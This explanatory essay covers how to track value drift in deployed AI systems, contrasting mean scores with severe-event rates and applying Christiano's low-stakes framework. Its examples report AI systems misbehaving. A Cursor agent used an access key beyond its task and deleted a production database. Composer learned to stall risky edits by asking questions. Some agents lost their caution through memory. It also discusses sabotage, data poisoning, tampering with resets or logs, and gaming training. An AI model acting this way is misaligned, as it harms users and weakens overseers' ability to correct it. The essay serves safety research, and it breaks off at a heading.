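# High-stakes and low-stakes failures in tracking AI value drift: when to average behaviour and when to count severe events

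## Value drift and the numbers used to summarise it

Value drift is a change in the priorities that an AI system's behaviour expresses, caused after release by an update, a stored memory, or the system's reflection on its own past work. The *value drift* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, applies the term both to a person whose beliefs shift with experience and to an AI system that comes to interpret its goals differently as it learns.

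For years, value drift after release was hardly a problem, because companies trained a model, froze it, tested it and released the version they had tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out how much safety testing depends on that freezing. If a system keeps learning in use, the test results soon stop applying to the version people are using. Someone then has to keep measuring its behaviour and summarise thousands of tasks and conversations in a few numbers. The choice of numbers should depend a good deal on how much harm one action can do.

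### How a released system changes

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the mechanisms of adaptation by how long their effects last. A chatbot may adjust to what a user said and lose the adjustment when the session ends. It may save information that later sessions can read. Or its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, may change. An adjustment that disappears with the session is not drift, since the next session starts from the same place, but saved information and weight changes can accumulate.

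Weight updates can come quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions in a loop that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from use of the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs the new model through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. At one point the training unintentionally taught Composer to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward carried no penalty for code it had not written. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed and changed the reward.

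Memory can change an agent's behaviour without any change to its weights. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. The agents first completed harmless tasks and kept notes on how they had done them, and then received harmful requests. With the notes, all seven underlying models were less safe on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without the notes and 50% with them. The figure was 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with padding of the same length, so longer prompts don't explain the increase. The researchers' explanation is that the notes were all about completing tasks and included nothing about when to stop.

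*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent that had distilled strategies from three rounds of software tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The paper also sketches a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds nobody requested because its memory links refunds with good ratings.

Reflection is the newest route to value drift and has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and reorganises its memory, either automatically or after a person has approved the changes. It is meant to capture such things as recurring mistakes and a team's preferences, but it could also store an agent's conclusions about its goals. *How might continual learning affect safety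 and alignment?* gives the example of an agent that notices a conflict between being helpful and being harmless and settles it by ranking one above the other. Lasting memory would preserve that conclusion after the chat ended and spread it to every copy that shares the memory. No experiment has yet tested this argument. Memory can also cause drift without any reflection on goals. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how an agent that repeatedly summarises its own summaries can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one.

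### Priorities and abilities

A system can become more dangerous by gaining new abilities or by becoming more willing to use those it already has. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish between capabilities, which are what a system can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. Value drift is a change in propensities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates both kinds of change with a hypothetical coding assistant. In one scenario, the assistant's capabilities grow as it learns more about exploiting vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them. In another, its values drift because users push back when it refuses requests, most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons, and updates that favour satisfied users gradually make it more willing to comply.

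A single score can easily confuse a loss of caution with a gain in competence. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which the notes had flipped an agent from safe to unsafe behaviour, and found that in some of them the notes had only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously bungled. With Claude-4.5-Sonnet, these fixes accounted for 38.9% of the flips on a benchmark of household tasks, but only 9.1% on BrowserART. The distinction may not matter to an operator deciding whether to withdraw a version, since the harm is the same, but anyone claiming that the system's values have moved needs to look at how the agent failed before as well as whether it succeeded afterwards.

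### A minimal tracking programme

The unit of tracking is the version, which is the system between two updates, including its weights, stored memory and standing instructions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) offers a usable test of what to include in the saved copy of each version: information belongs there if it outlasts the event that produced it and can affect later reasoning or action.

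1. Fix a set of tasks, or fix a rule for sampling tasks from real use.
2. Save each version that is to be scored.
3. Run each version on the tasks and grade every episode (one task or conversation from start to finish) by the same standard.
4. Compare the result with that of a baseline version, an earlier version that stays the same throughout.

The comparison can be a simple subtraction. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures changes in opinion by subtracting the probability of each stance on a topic at one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from its probability at another. The paper studies training before release, but the same calculation works after release.

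Keeping the tasks fixed is important when measuring drift. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, from the twenty months in which it was heading for collapse. Violations increased as the agent's memory filled, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. On a chart of violations over time, this change in the emails would have looked like a change in the agent.

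To fix this, they froze copies of the memory at several stages and ran the same test inputs against each copy, in read-only mode so that the tests would not add to it. They also ran every input with no memory, and attributed a violation to memory only if the run without it was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had stored. Even under these stricter rules, violations rose as memory grew.

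The natural baseline for measuring drift is the version that passed the tests at release. Comparing each version only with the previous one catches a sudden drop but can miss a slow decline. Suppose each update lowers a safety score by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to trigger an alarm. With one update every five hours, the score would fall by about 14 points in a month. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the planning software of self-driving cars, scores updates against the starting checkpoint. It also counts the individual cases that got worse and reports the worst stage in the sequence, because a good final average could hide both.

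Whether to use fixed tasks or fresh samples depends on what one wants to learn. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a random sample of ordinary inputs and a set of difficult inputs, chosen because some agent had already gone wrong on them in a pilot. The difficult set makes a change easier to see, but they warn that its violation rates are not the rates users would encounter. Estimating how often something happens in real use requires a sample of real use. Since real use changes, the baseline version should run on the same sample.

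Ideally, the operator would repeat all these tests after every adaptation. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider that infeasible where systems adapt often and separately for each user, so in practice people test at intervals. Zhao and colleagues tested every 20 steps.

### Mean score, severe-event rate and worst case

Once the episodes have grades, there are several ways to summarise them, and they can disagree.

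The **mean score** is the average of a behaviour grade over many episodes. It is useful for measuring how well a version behaves on the whole. Cursor published results of this kind for an updated Composer, reporting that users kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. These results are useful, but they don't show whether any single edit did serious damage.

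A severe event is an action so harmful that it is unacceptable even if very rare. The **severe-event rate** is the probability that one episode, drawn from ordinary use, contains such an event. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* writes a closely related quantity as P(C(M(x))), with x drawn from D, where x is an input, M(x) is the action that the system M proposes, C is a detector that flags catastrophic actions, and D is the distribution of inputs. The rate depends on the inputs as well as the system, so it may rise when a coding assistant moves from hobbyists' projects to hospital servers, even if the assistant has not changed.

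The number of episodes also matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts by observing that models answering billions of queries a day will show even rare behaviours. At one severe event per million episodes, a billion episodes a day would produce about a thousand severe events daily.

The **worst case** is the most harmful behaviour that any possible input could produce, however unlikely that input is. Defenders want to know about it when an attacker can search freely for the one input that works. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) divided alignment into two regimes along these lines. The aim is good average performance where no single action is catastrophic, and avoiding worst-case failures where catastrophe is possible.

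The worst case is a rather insensitive measure of drift. Deployed agents choose their outputs partly at random, and *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) describes their unsafe behaviours as improbable but reachable. If some input can trigger the same terrible behaviour in both the old and new versions, a hundredfold increase in that behaviour's likelihood would raise the severe-event rate but leave the worst case unchanged.

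### Two versions of one assistant

Suppose an assistant manages customer records for small businesses. Its operator samples 10,000 episodes from version A, the baseline, and 10,000 from version B, produced by a later update. A minor fault is something like a misfiled note, which a clerk can fix in a minute.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Minor faults | 500 | 300 |
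| Irreversible deletions of customer data | 0 | 1 |
| Episodes with any fault | 5.00% | 3.01% |

If a clean episode scores 1 and a faulty one 0, the mean score rises from 0.95 to about 0.97, and the deletion lowers it by only one hundredth of a percentage point. B may well be the more dangerous version, even though the update looks like a clear success on a chart of mean scores. It avoided 200 minor faults, which perhaps saved a clerk a few hours, but permanently losing its customer records would harm a business far more. One deletion is weak evidence, however. A version that deletes data once in 10,000 episodes on average would show no deletions in a sample of this size about 37% of the time, so A could be just as dangerous.

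On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent had run into a credential problem in a test environment, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. Nobody has shown that drift contributed to it. Railway later restored the data, so a deletion that had looked irreversible disrupted PocketOS and its customers for a few days. The agent would have behaved the same way if Railway had kept no copies.

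Version B has the better mean score, but version A has the better record on severe events. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes settings in which only average behaviour over long periods matters. An operator in such a setting should keep B, while one who cannot count on a provider like Railway to restore the records has reason to go back to A.

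## Deciding whether a failure is low-stakes or high-stakes

In *low stakes alignment* (April 2021), Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, defines a setting as low-stakes when no small group of decisions matters much. The system's average behaviour matters instead, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can do unacceptable harm before anyone corrects the system.

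### The cost of one decision and the wait for a correction

The formal version describes a system that receives a series of inputs and produces an output for each. Christiano writes U_t(y) for the expected utility (roughly, how well things will turn out) if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves well at every later step. The definition needs two quantities:

- ρ (rho) is a bound on how much U_t can differ between one output and another. It is the most that a single decision can cost.
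- k is the retraining latency, the number of decisions a system makes before data on its errors can change its behaviour. If k is 1,000, an error at step 1 can first affect what the system does at step 1,001.

The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. ρk is the damage the system would do if it made the worst possible choice k times in a row. Suppose an assistant makes 2,000 decisions between corrections (k), and the worst possible decision costs $2 to fix (ρ). Then ρk is $4,000, which is tiny if the records it manages are worth $50 million. Christiano also uses ρ and k to bound how far a system that keeps retraining can fall behind a well-behaved one, and the bound is only informative when ρk is small.

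Because U_t assumes good behaviour afterwards, ρ already leaves out any damage that later good decisions would repair. A misfiled note counts for almost nothing, since the system or a clerk can refile it, but a payment to a fraudster counts in full because no later decision brings the money back.

The latency k is measured in decisions, not hours. Even with Cursor's five-hour retraining loop, k is large if Composer makes millions of edits in that time.

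Christiano gives no threshold for "small", and the answer may depend on whose losses we count. An operator with a thousand business customers could survive losing one customer's records, but that customer might not. It therefore seems sensible to compare ρk with what is at stake for the people who would bear the loss.

The definition also requires the correction process to be safe. Christiano notes that AI systems must not be able to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from people. If an agent can switch off the logs or alter the data that would reveal its errors, those errors may never be corrected, and k has no upper limit.

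### What "catastrophic" means

Christiano had made a similar distinction five years earlier. *Learning with catastrophes*, first posted in May 2016, describes a catastrophe as something people would not tolerate "even a single time".

Whether an action is catastrophic in this technical sense depends on what people will accept, not on the number of casualties. A catastrophic action is a severe event, and it stays unacceptable even if the system does what people want the rest of the time. For example, an AI adding a backdoor to the software that runs its own datacentre would qualify, although it might hurt nobody that day.

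In Christiano's 2016 model, an agent goes through a series of episodes and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each. During training, a judge such as a quality analyst can examine the record of any episode and say whether it is catastrophic. The judge should call an episode catastrophic only if the agent decided very badly in a situation it could reasonably have been expected to handle. In real use there is no time to consult the judge, and one catastrophic episode means immediate failure. Christiano therefore describes performance with two separate numbers, the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if no catastrophe happens. These are similar to the severe-event rate and the mean score.

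By 2021 Christiano was dividing alignment roughly into "low stakes and handling catastrophes", though he said he didn't quite know how to formulate the second part. Daniel Ziegler, who led the 2022 work on adversarial training, credited the split to Christiano in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Ziegler said catastrophes would remain a problem even if developers could score any decision correctly, because scoring every decision in use might be too expensive, and the system would then have to get things right without it. Asked how low the risk had to be, he said only "very, very low", but he thought more recoverable failures might be tolerable at some low rate.

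People draw the line in very different places. Christiano's 2016 example of a high-stakes failure is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, reserve "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and exclude a self-driving car crash because fatal crashes already happen regularly. That threshold is too high for a carmaker, but the reasoning behind it is useful at any scale. For most risks they recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy of releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and then tightening the safeguards. For severe harms they want precautions in advance, because even the first incident would be too harmful to accept as a way of learning. An operator can sort the failures on its own list by asking whether it would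 be acceptable to find out about each one by seeing it happen.

Whether a failure is low-stakes or high-stakes depends on how much harm it would cause, not on how likely it is. After classifying a failure, the operator has to measure its probability. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns against treating alignment as solved once individual failures are rare enough.

### An assumption about the environment

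When the low-stakes idea appeared, Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, liked it as a way to set aside distributional shift, the difference between the inputs a system has learned from and those it receives later. But Shah didn't think it was an especially clean subproblem, and suggested that assuming the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function would give one just as clean.

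Christiano replied that it was unclear what this alternative meant. Several rules may fit all the training examples but give different answers on a new input, and there is no obvious fact about which rule the system is "trying" to follow. The low-stakes assumption, by contrast, is about the problem to be solved. Some real tasks have low stakes, but the assumption does not excuse a training method that introduces high stakes of its own.

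Shah had similarly defended the idea on the grounds that it makes an assumption about the environment, which is an input to the problem, rather than about the AI system, which is the output. Christiano agreed that this might be the core of its appeal, and Shah rewrote the assessment to say so. But Christiano conceded that the utility function in the definition depends partly on the training procedure, which leaves some room for cheating.

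An operator tracking value drift can classify failures by inspecting permissions, backups and review logs. A classification that relied on whether the system is still trying to do the right thing would be of little use, because drift puts that in doubt.

### A procedure for classifying failures

Most systems can fail in both ways, so the operator should classify each kind of action separately.

1. List the actions that the system can take.
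2. For each one, put a bound on the loss if it goes as badly as it plausibly could.
3. Estimate how soon someone would notice.
4. Check whether anyone could still undo the damage at that point.
5. Count the decisions the system would make before its behaviour could change.
6. Compare the loss from one such failure, and from k of them, with what the people affected can afford.

The list in step 1 should cover every action the system's credentials allow, not just those its task requires. For example, the Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database was supposed to be working in a test environment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point of twelve classes of action, ranging from reading records, through writing internal notes and contacting customers, to moving money, changing access rights and creating further agents.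 The paper attaches the list to a deployment, meaning a model with its tools, credentials and surroundings, because the same product poses different risks with read-only access than with production credentials.

Harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. Hsu and colleagues describe three agents that respectively retrieve data, construct a transaction and submit it, which together does something none could do alone. Sending a message is likewise more dangerous after an agent has read private files. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a rule that requires approval before an agent that has read data sends anything out. They replayed recorded attacks on agents and could link 29 successful ones to a particular action. The rule would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. This advantage is narrower than it looks,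 because all 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

For step 2, the type of action often matters more than how autonomous the system is. Hsu and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The read-only agent would be riskier if it had access to sensitive data.

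Step 4 is where people are most likely to be too optimistic. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for truly undoing an action:

- Someone has recorded the previous state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can already restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup cannot satisfy the last condition after a leak. Compensation is also different from restoration. For example, a refund for a cancelled flight returns the passenger's money but does not get them to a wedding.

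Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from read-only calls to irreversible ones. Of the 203 tools outside the mildest class, they put 115 in the most severe. These ratings are draft judgements about tools and don't measure how often agents do irreversible things. They are also hard to make consistently. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it. An operator would do well to have two people answer step 4 separately and to use the more severe answer until they resolve any disagreement.

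### Harm that takes several bad decisions

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply Christiano's test to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, a case in which a disaster would take more than one mistake. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and reset the datacentre. A separate process checks the paper before anyone uses it.

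The danger they analyse in most detail is sabotage, such as faking data. They write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that would produce an unacceptable outcome, and ask whether the agent could take that many in one run. Since they can't tell which errors would slip past the checks or what those errors would do, they assume every error is as harmful as it could be.

The value of Z makes a large difference. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance of at least one bad action is 63%, but the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. The setting is therefore high-stakes if Z = 1, but if Z = 5 the operator has a reasonable margin and can widen it by lowering the error rate.

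The weakest assumption in this calculation is that errors are independent, because a system trying to cause harm might time its errors so that they add up. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to stop errors from accumulating across runs, but acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets or coordinate with other copies without communicating. They think the low-stakes claim is plausible for their sealed datacentre but probably not for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

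### Hard cases

If a support chatbot tells a customer that a shop closes at six when it closes at five, the failure is low-stakes. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls such failures informational, because the user can notice the error and discard the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. If the chatbot can also cancel orders, a similar misunderstanding may lead it to cancel one by mistake. Even a chatbot without tools can do permanent harm if it gives a wrong answer about a drug dose and the patient acts on it before anyone notices.

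Deleting a database is low-stakes if the operator can quickly restore it from a recent, separate backup, because only a few hours' work is lost. Without a backup, the operator loses the whole database. PocketOS was between these two cases because it had to rely on Railway for the recovery. Even a good backup may not restore everything. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. Similarly, removing a table that an agent had added to a database could delete a row that someone else had since put in it, even though the database would look exactly as it did before the agent acted.

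Tainted training data is harder to classify. Suppose an agent preparing data for the next model slips in examples that would make that model misbehave. One batch could affect every copy of the new model, but it does nothing until the company trains on it. If staff check the batch before training and catch the tampering, they can discard it and lose only some work. If their check would miss the tampering, the failure is high-stakes, even if weeks pass before training begins. The same goes for insecure code in a program that seldom runs. In both cases the operator can wait to review the work until just before it is used, and doesn't need to interrupt the agent as it acts.

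Suppose an assistant with a billion users begins to flatter them slightly. Even a thousand flattering answers would matter little, so the failure is low-stakes by the verbal definition. The formal test requires more care because, with one answer per user per day and a month between corrections, k is 30 billion. If each flattering answer did a hundredth of a cent of harm, ρk would be $3 million. But the value at stake also grows with the number of users. If each answer were worth one cent to the person who received it, a month's answers would be worth $300 million, a hundred times the harm.

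This favourable result depends on the correction working. If users rate flattering answers higher and the company trains on those ratings, retraining on schedule will make the problem worse, because the data do not record flattery as an error. Average behaviour is still the right measure, as long as the grade penalises flattery. Encouraging someone in a dangerous plan is a different failure, and the operator should list it separately as high-stakes.

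Christiano's own hard case is a world whose safeguards force any big change, such as a change to infrastructure or government, to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. No AI system there can seize power suddenly, and every decision is low-stakes. Things can still gradually go very badly if people don't understand what the systems are doing. In another episode of the podcast, AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a society in which machines do virtually all the important cognitive work and have goals significantly at odds with what people want, as if every human had ten bad employees. Social arrangements might restrain the machines for a while, but Christiano's best guess was that the machines would eventually achieve their goals.

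A low-stakes failure can therefore do enormous harm in total. It is low-stakes because there is time to correct it, but people can waste that time if they cannot recognise the errors. In Christiano's slow world, graders who didn't understand the individual steps might keep giving them good marks as conditions worsened. Shah and colleagues class gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little, as a risk that needs its own approach, and leave it outside the scope of their paper.

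### When the setting changes and the model does not

A failure can move between low-stakes and high-stakes without any drift, because the stakes depend on the setting. For example, the assistant that manages records for small businesses might make 2,000 decisions a day for 1,000 businesses, each with records worth $50,000, or $50 million in all. The operator keeps each nightly backup for seven days, and restoring one loses at most $500 of recent work. The same model runs in every row of this table.

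| What the assistant can do | Time to notice and correct | ρ | k | ρk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit notes | One day | $2 | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Edit notes | One month | $2 | 60,000 | $120,000 |
| Also delete a business's records | One day | $500 | 2,000 | $1 million |
| Also delete a business's records | One month | $50,000 | 60,000 | $3 billion |

For edits to notes, slower review multiplies k by 30, but the total loss is still only about 0.25% of the value at stake. For deletions, slower review also multiplies ρ by 100, because the last good backup has expired by the time anyone looks for it. The $3 billion upper bound is more than the value at stake, which the actual loss can't exceed because the assistant can't destroy the same records twice. But a business would now lose all its records from a single deletion. With daily review, the worst case is 2% of the value at stake, and whether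 that counts as small is for the operator and its customers to decide.

New permissions are fairly easy to spot because someone usually has to grant them. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can also outgrow its limits without anyone deciding that it should, as its tools, credentials and surroundings change. Review can weaken in a similar way. If a bank requires a person to approve every important action, but the logs show people approving everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that works without such approval. They suggest occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

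Longer unsupervised runs have the same effect as slower review, because an agent makes more decisions before anyone checks them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was working on its own for longer.

Updates can change the stakes too. Buhl and colleagues note that an agent which keeps learning may discover more harmful actions, so that sabotage takes fewer steps. The number of steps, Z, might fall from five to one while the error rate stayed the same, so a chart of the error rate would not show the change. The operator should therefore go through the list again after any update that adds abilities and after any change to permissions, backups or review.

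## Tracking average scores where errors can be corrected

Once an operator classifies a failure as low-stakes, the mean score is the right number to track. A misfiled note takes a clerk about a minute to fix, no matter whose it is, so 300 of them do about the same harm whether they happen in one week or over a year. The operator can therefore calculate the total harm from just the average harm per episode and the number of episodes.

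### Why the average is enough

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* gives a more formal version of this argument. It compares the real system with an aligned one that chooses well at every step. U_t(y) is the utility of choosing y at step t, given good behaviour afterwards, so the position after the real system's choice at step t has the same value as it would if the system chose well at step t+1. The total gap between the two systems is therefore the sum of the losses from each decision, or the average loss times the number of decisions.

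That sum is just as valid when the stakes are high. When they are low, no single loss in the sum exceeds a small bound, ρ, so a moderate sample gives a good estimate of the average, and people can tolerate the mistakes the system makes while it learns.

Online learning studies how large the sum can get when a system makes a decision, observes the resulting loss and adjusts. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines regret as the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the learner eventually does as well on average as that fixed decision.

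Christiano's goal for a low-stakes system is total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, where ρ is the utility lost through a bad decision, k is the retraining latency, T is the number of decisions and O means "up to a constant factor". The allowed shortfall grows in proportion to ρ and k, but only with the square root of T. If a system makes 100 times as many decisions, the limit on its shortfall is ten times as high in total and a tenth as high per decision.

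Suppose ρ = 1, k = 1,000 and T = 10^8. The square root of T is 10^4, so the total shortfall is of order 10^7, or 0.1 per decision. The table ignores the constant factor.

| Decisions (T) | Total, ρk√T | Per decision | Per decision with the tighter bound, ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10^8 | 10^7 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 10^10 | 10^8 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

In the first row, Christiano's bound is 1 per decision, which is uninformative because the loss from a single decision can never exceed 1. In general, the bound is only informative after more than k² decisions. For the assistant with a billion users and a month between corrections, k was 30 billion, so reaching k² decisions would take about 2.5 billion years.

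Splitting the decisions among k separate learners gives a tighter bound. The learners take turns, so each makes every k-th decision and has the result of its last one before its next turn. Each learner falls short by about ρ√(T/k) over its T/k decisions, so together they fall short by about ρ√(kT), which puts k under the root as well. The bound then becomes informative after roughly k decisions, which is a month for that assistant.

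### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes that developers can compute U_t exactly and train on it. Christiano concedes that they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. He would accept a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one.

A training signal that is consistently wrong is a more serious problem. Buhl and colleagues give a bound for this case, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases in which a system still makes mistakes after it has learned to do well by the signal. The second term grows in proportion to T, so each decision adds a loss of ρε′ that retraining cannot remove. If ε′ is 1% in the example above, this loss is 0.01 per decision. By 10^10 decisions, the loss per decision from learning has fallen to the same level, and after that most of the loss comes from the faulty signal.

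Retraining also has to keep working when it is repeated. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they were at best slightly better than a linear network, about the simplest kind. Penalising large weights or resetting a few little-used units throughout training prevented the decline.

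Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, with the decline starting after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in an 83-million-parameter model.

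Commercial models are far larger than those tested, and the problem starts later in larger models, so an operator might never reach it. But the delay grows less than proportionally with size, and nobody has run the test on a model of commercial scale. Developers can avoid the problem by training a new network from scratch on old and new data together, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the usual practice, but this takes longer and so increases k.

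The last assumption is that the loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill from any point leads to the bottom. The square-root bound is a theorem for losses of this kind. The losses of neural networks have many dips, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network in small downhill steps, can settle in a poor one.

Christiano expects a similar result anyway. If gradient descent can't find the best network, that handicaps unaligned models as well as aligned ones, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Anyone proposing an alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is roughly what the bound requires. Christiano calls part of this argument heuristic. In 2021 the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it, and he was prepared to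 change his mind if other experiments weren't. Plasticity loss seems like a reason for some doubt, because a network that learns more slowly the longer it trains will fall further behind each time its inputs change.

### A safety case that tolerates some errors

In a 2025 paper, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketch how a developer might use this reasoning to defend a real deployment. They outline a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in their case is the research agent in the sealed datacentre.

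Developers would train it by debate. Two copies of the model argue over an answer, a model that imitates human judges picks the winner, and training rewards the copies accordingly. In the form of debate the paper has in mind, one copy breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy, even on questions too hard for people to check directly. The argument has four main claims:

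1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, online training keeps the error rate from drifting past ε, which is somewhat larger than ε′.
4. The setting can tolerate an error rate of ε.

The third claim is about drift. The developer would put every answer and action through debate and retrain the model every k steps on the same reward, so the pressure towards honesty would continue after release. Buhl and colleagues consider this argument straightforward, but the developer would still have to show that retraining was frequent enough and reached every copy of the model. The fourth claim depends on the assumption that serious sabotage takes several bad actions in one run. If both claims hold, the developer can judge safety by the error rate, which is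 an average, and needs to act only if that rate approaches ε.

The first two claims have the largest gaps. A model might deliberately avoid trying strategies that training would reward, so that they aren't reinforced, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to rule this out. They also have only weak evidence that gradient descent would find the best play in a realistic amount of time. A dishonest debater might win with an argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic that a new form of debate prevents this, but it works only if small changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the answer, an assumption they can't yet support. The human judgements also have to be free of large systematic errors. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not reliably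 otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Gaps in the second claim also weaken the third. If debate rewards a certain kind of wrong answer, retraining on its verdicts will preserve those errors, and an error rate calculated from the same verdicts will not count them. The developer therefore needs to estimate the error rate independently of the training signal.

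### Measuring a change in the mean

An operator can measure whether the average score has moved without settling this theory. The first step is to draw episodes at random from real use. It is best to take at most one or two from each user, because one user with oddly formatted files might produce the same fault fifty times.

The operator should then mix the episodes from the two versions, remove anything that identifies the version and have them graded in random order. Graders who know which version is new may see an improvement because they expect one. If the grader is an AI model, the operator should freeze it and have it regrade a batch of old episodes each time. If those episodes' scores change, the grading has drifted.

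The number of episodes depends on the size of the change that the operator wants to detect. For error rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. A two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, has z₁ = 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ = 0.84. If the error rate rises from 4% to 6%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0948 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the operator needs about 1,860 episodes from each version.

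| Rise in error rate | Episodes per version |
|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 550 |
| 4% to 6% | 1,860 |
| 4% to 5% | 6,740 |
| 4% to 4.1% | 610,000 |

Detecting a change half as large requires grading roughly four times as many episodes. The number required hardly depends on how many episodes the system handles in total, so an operator with a billion users needs to grade about as many as an operator with a million.

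Imperfect graders increase the number of episodes needed to detect a change. If they miss a fifth of the faults in both versions, a rise from 4% to 6% looks like a rise from 3.2% to 4.8%, which takes about 2,350 episodes to detect.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only the tasks on which they differ carry information about the change. Suppose that after an update, 3% of all tasks go from good to bad and 1% go from bad to good. About 780 tasks would then be enough. This only works where the operator can replay a task safely, for example on a copy of the customer's records.

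At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, an operator who tested every version on 1,860 episodes would have to grade almost 9,000 episodes a day. Testing one version a day or a week in full would be more practical.

### Which baseline to use

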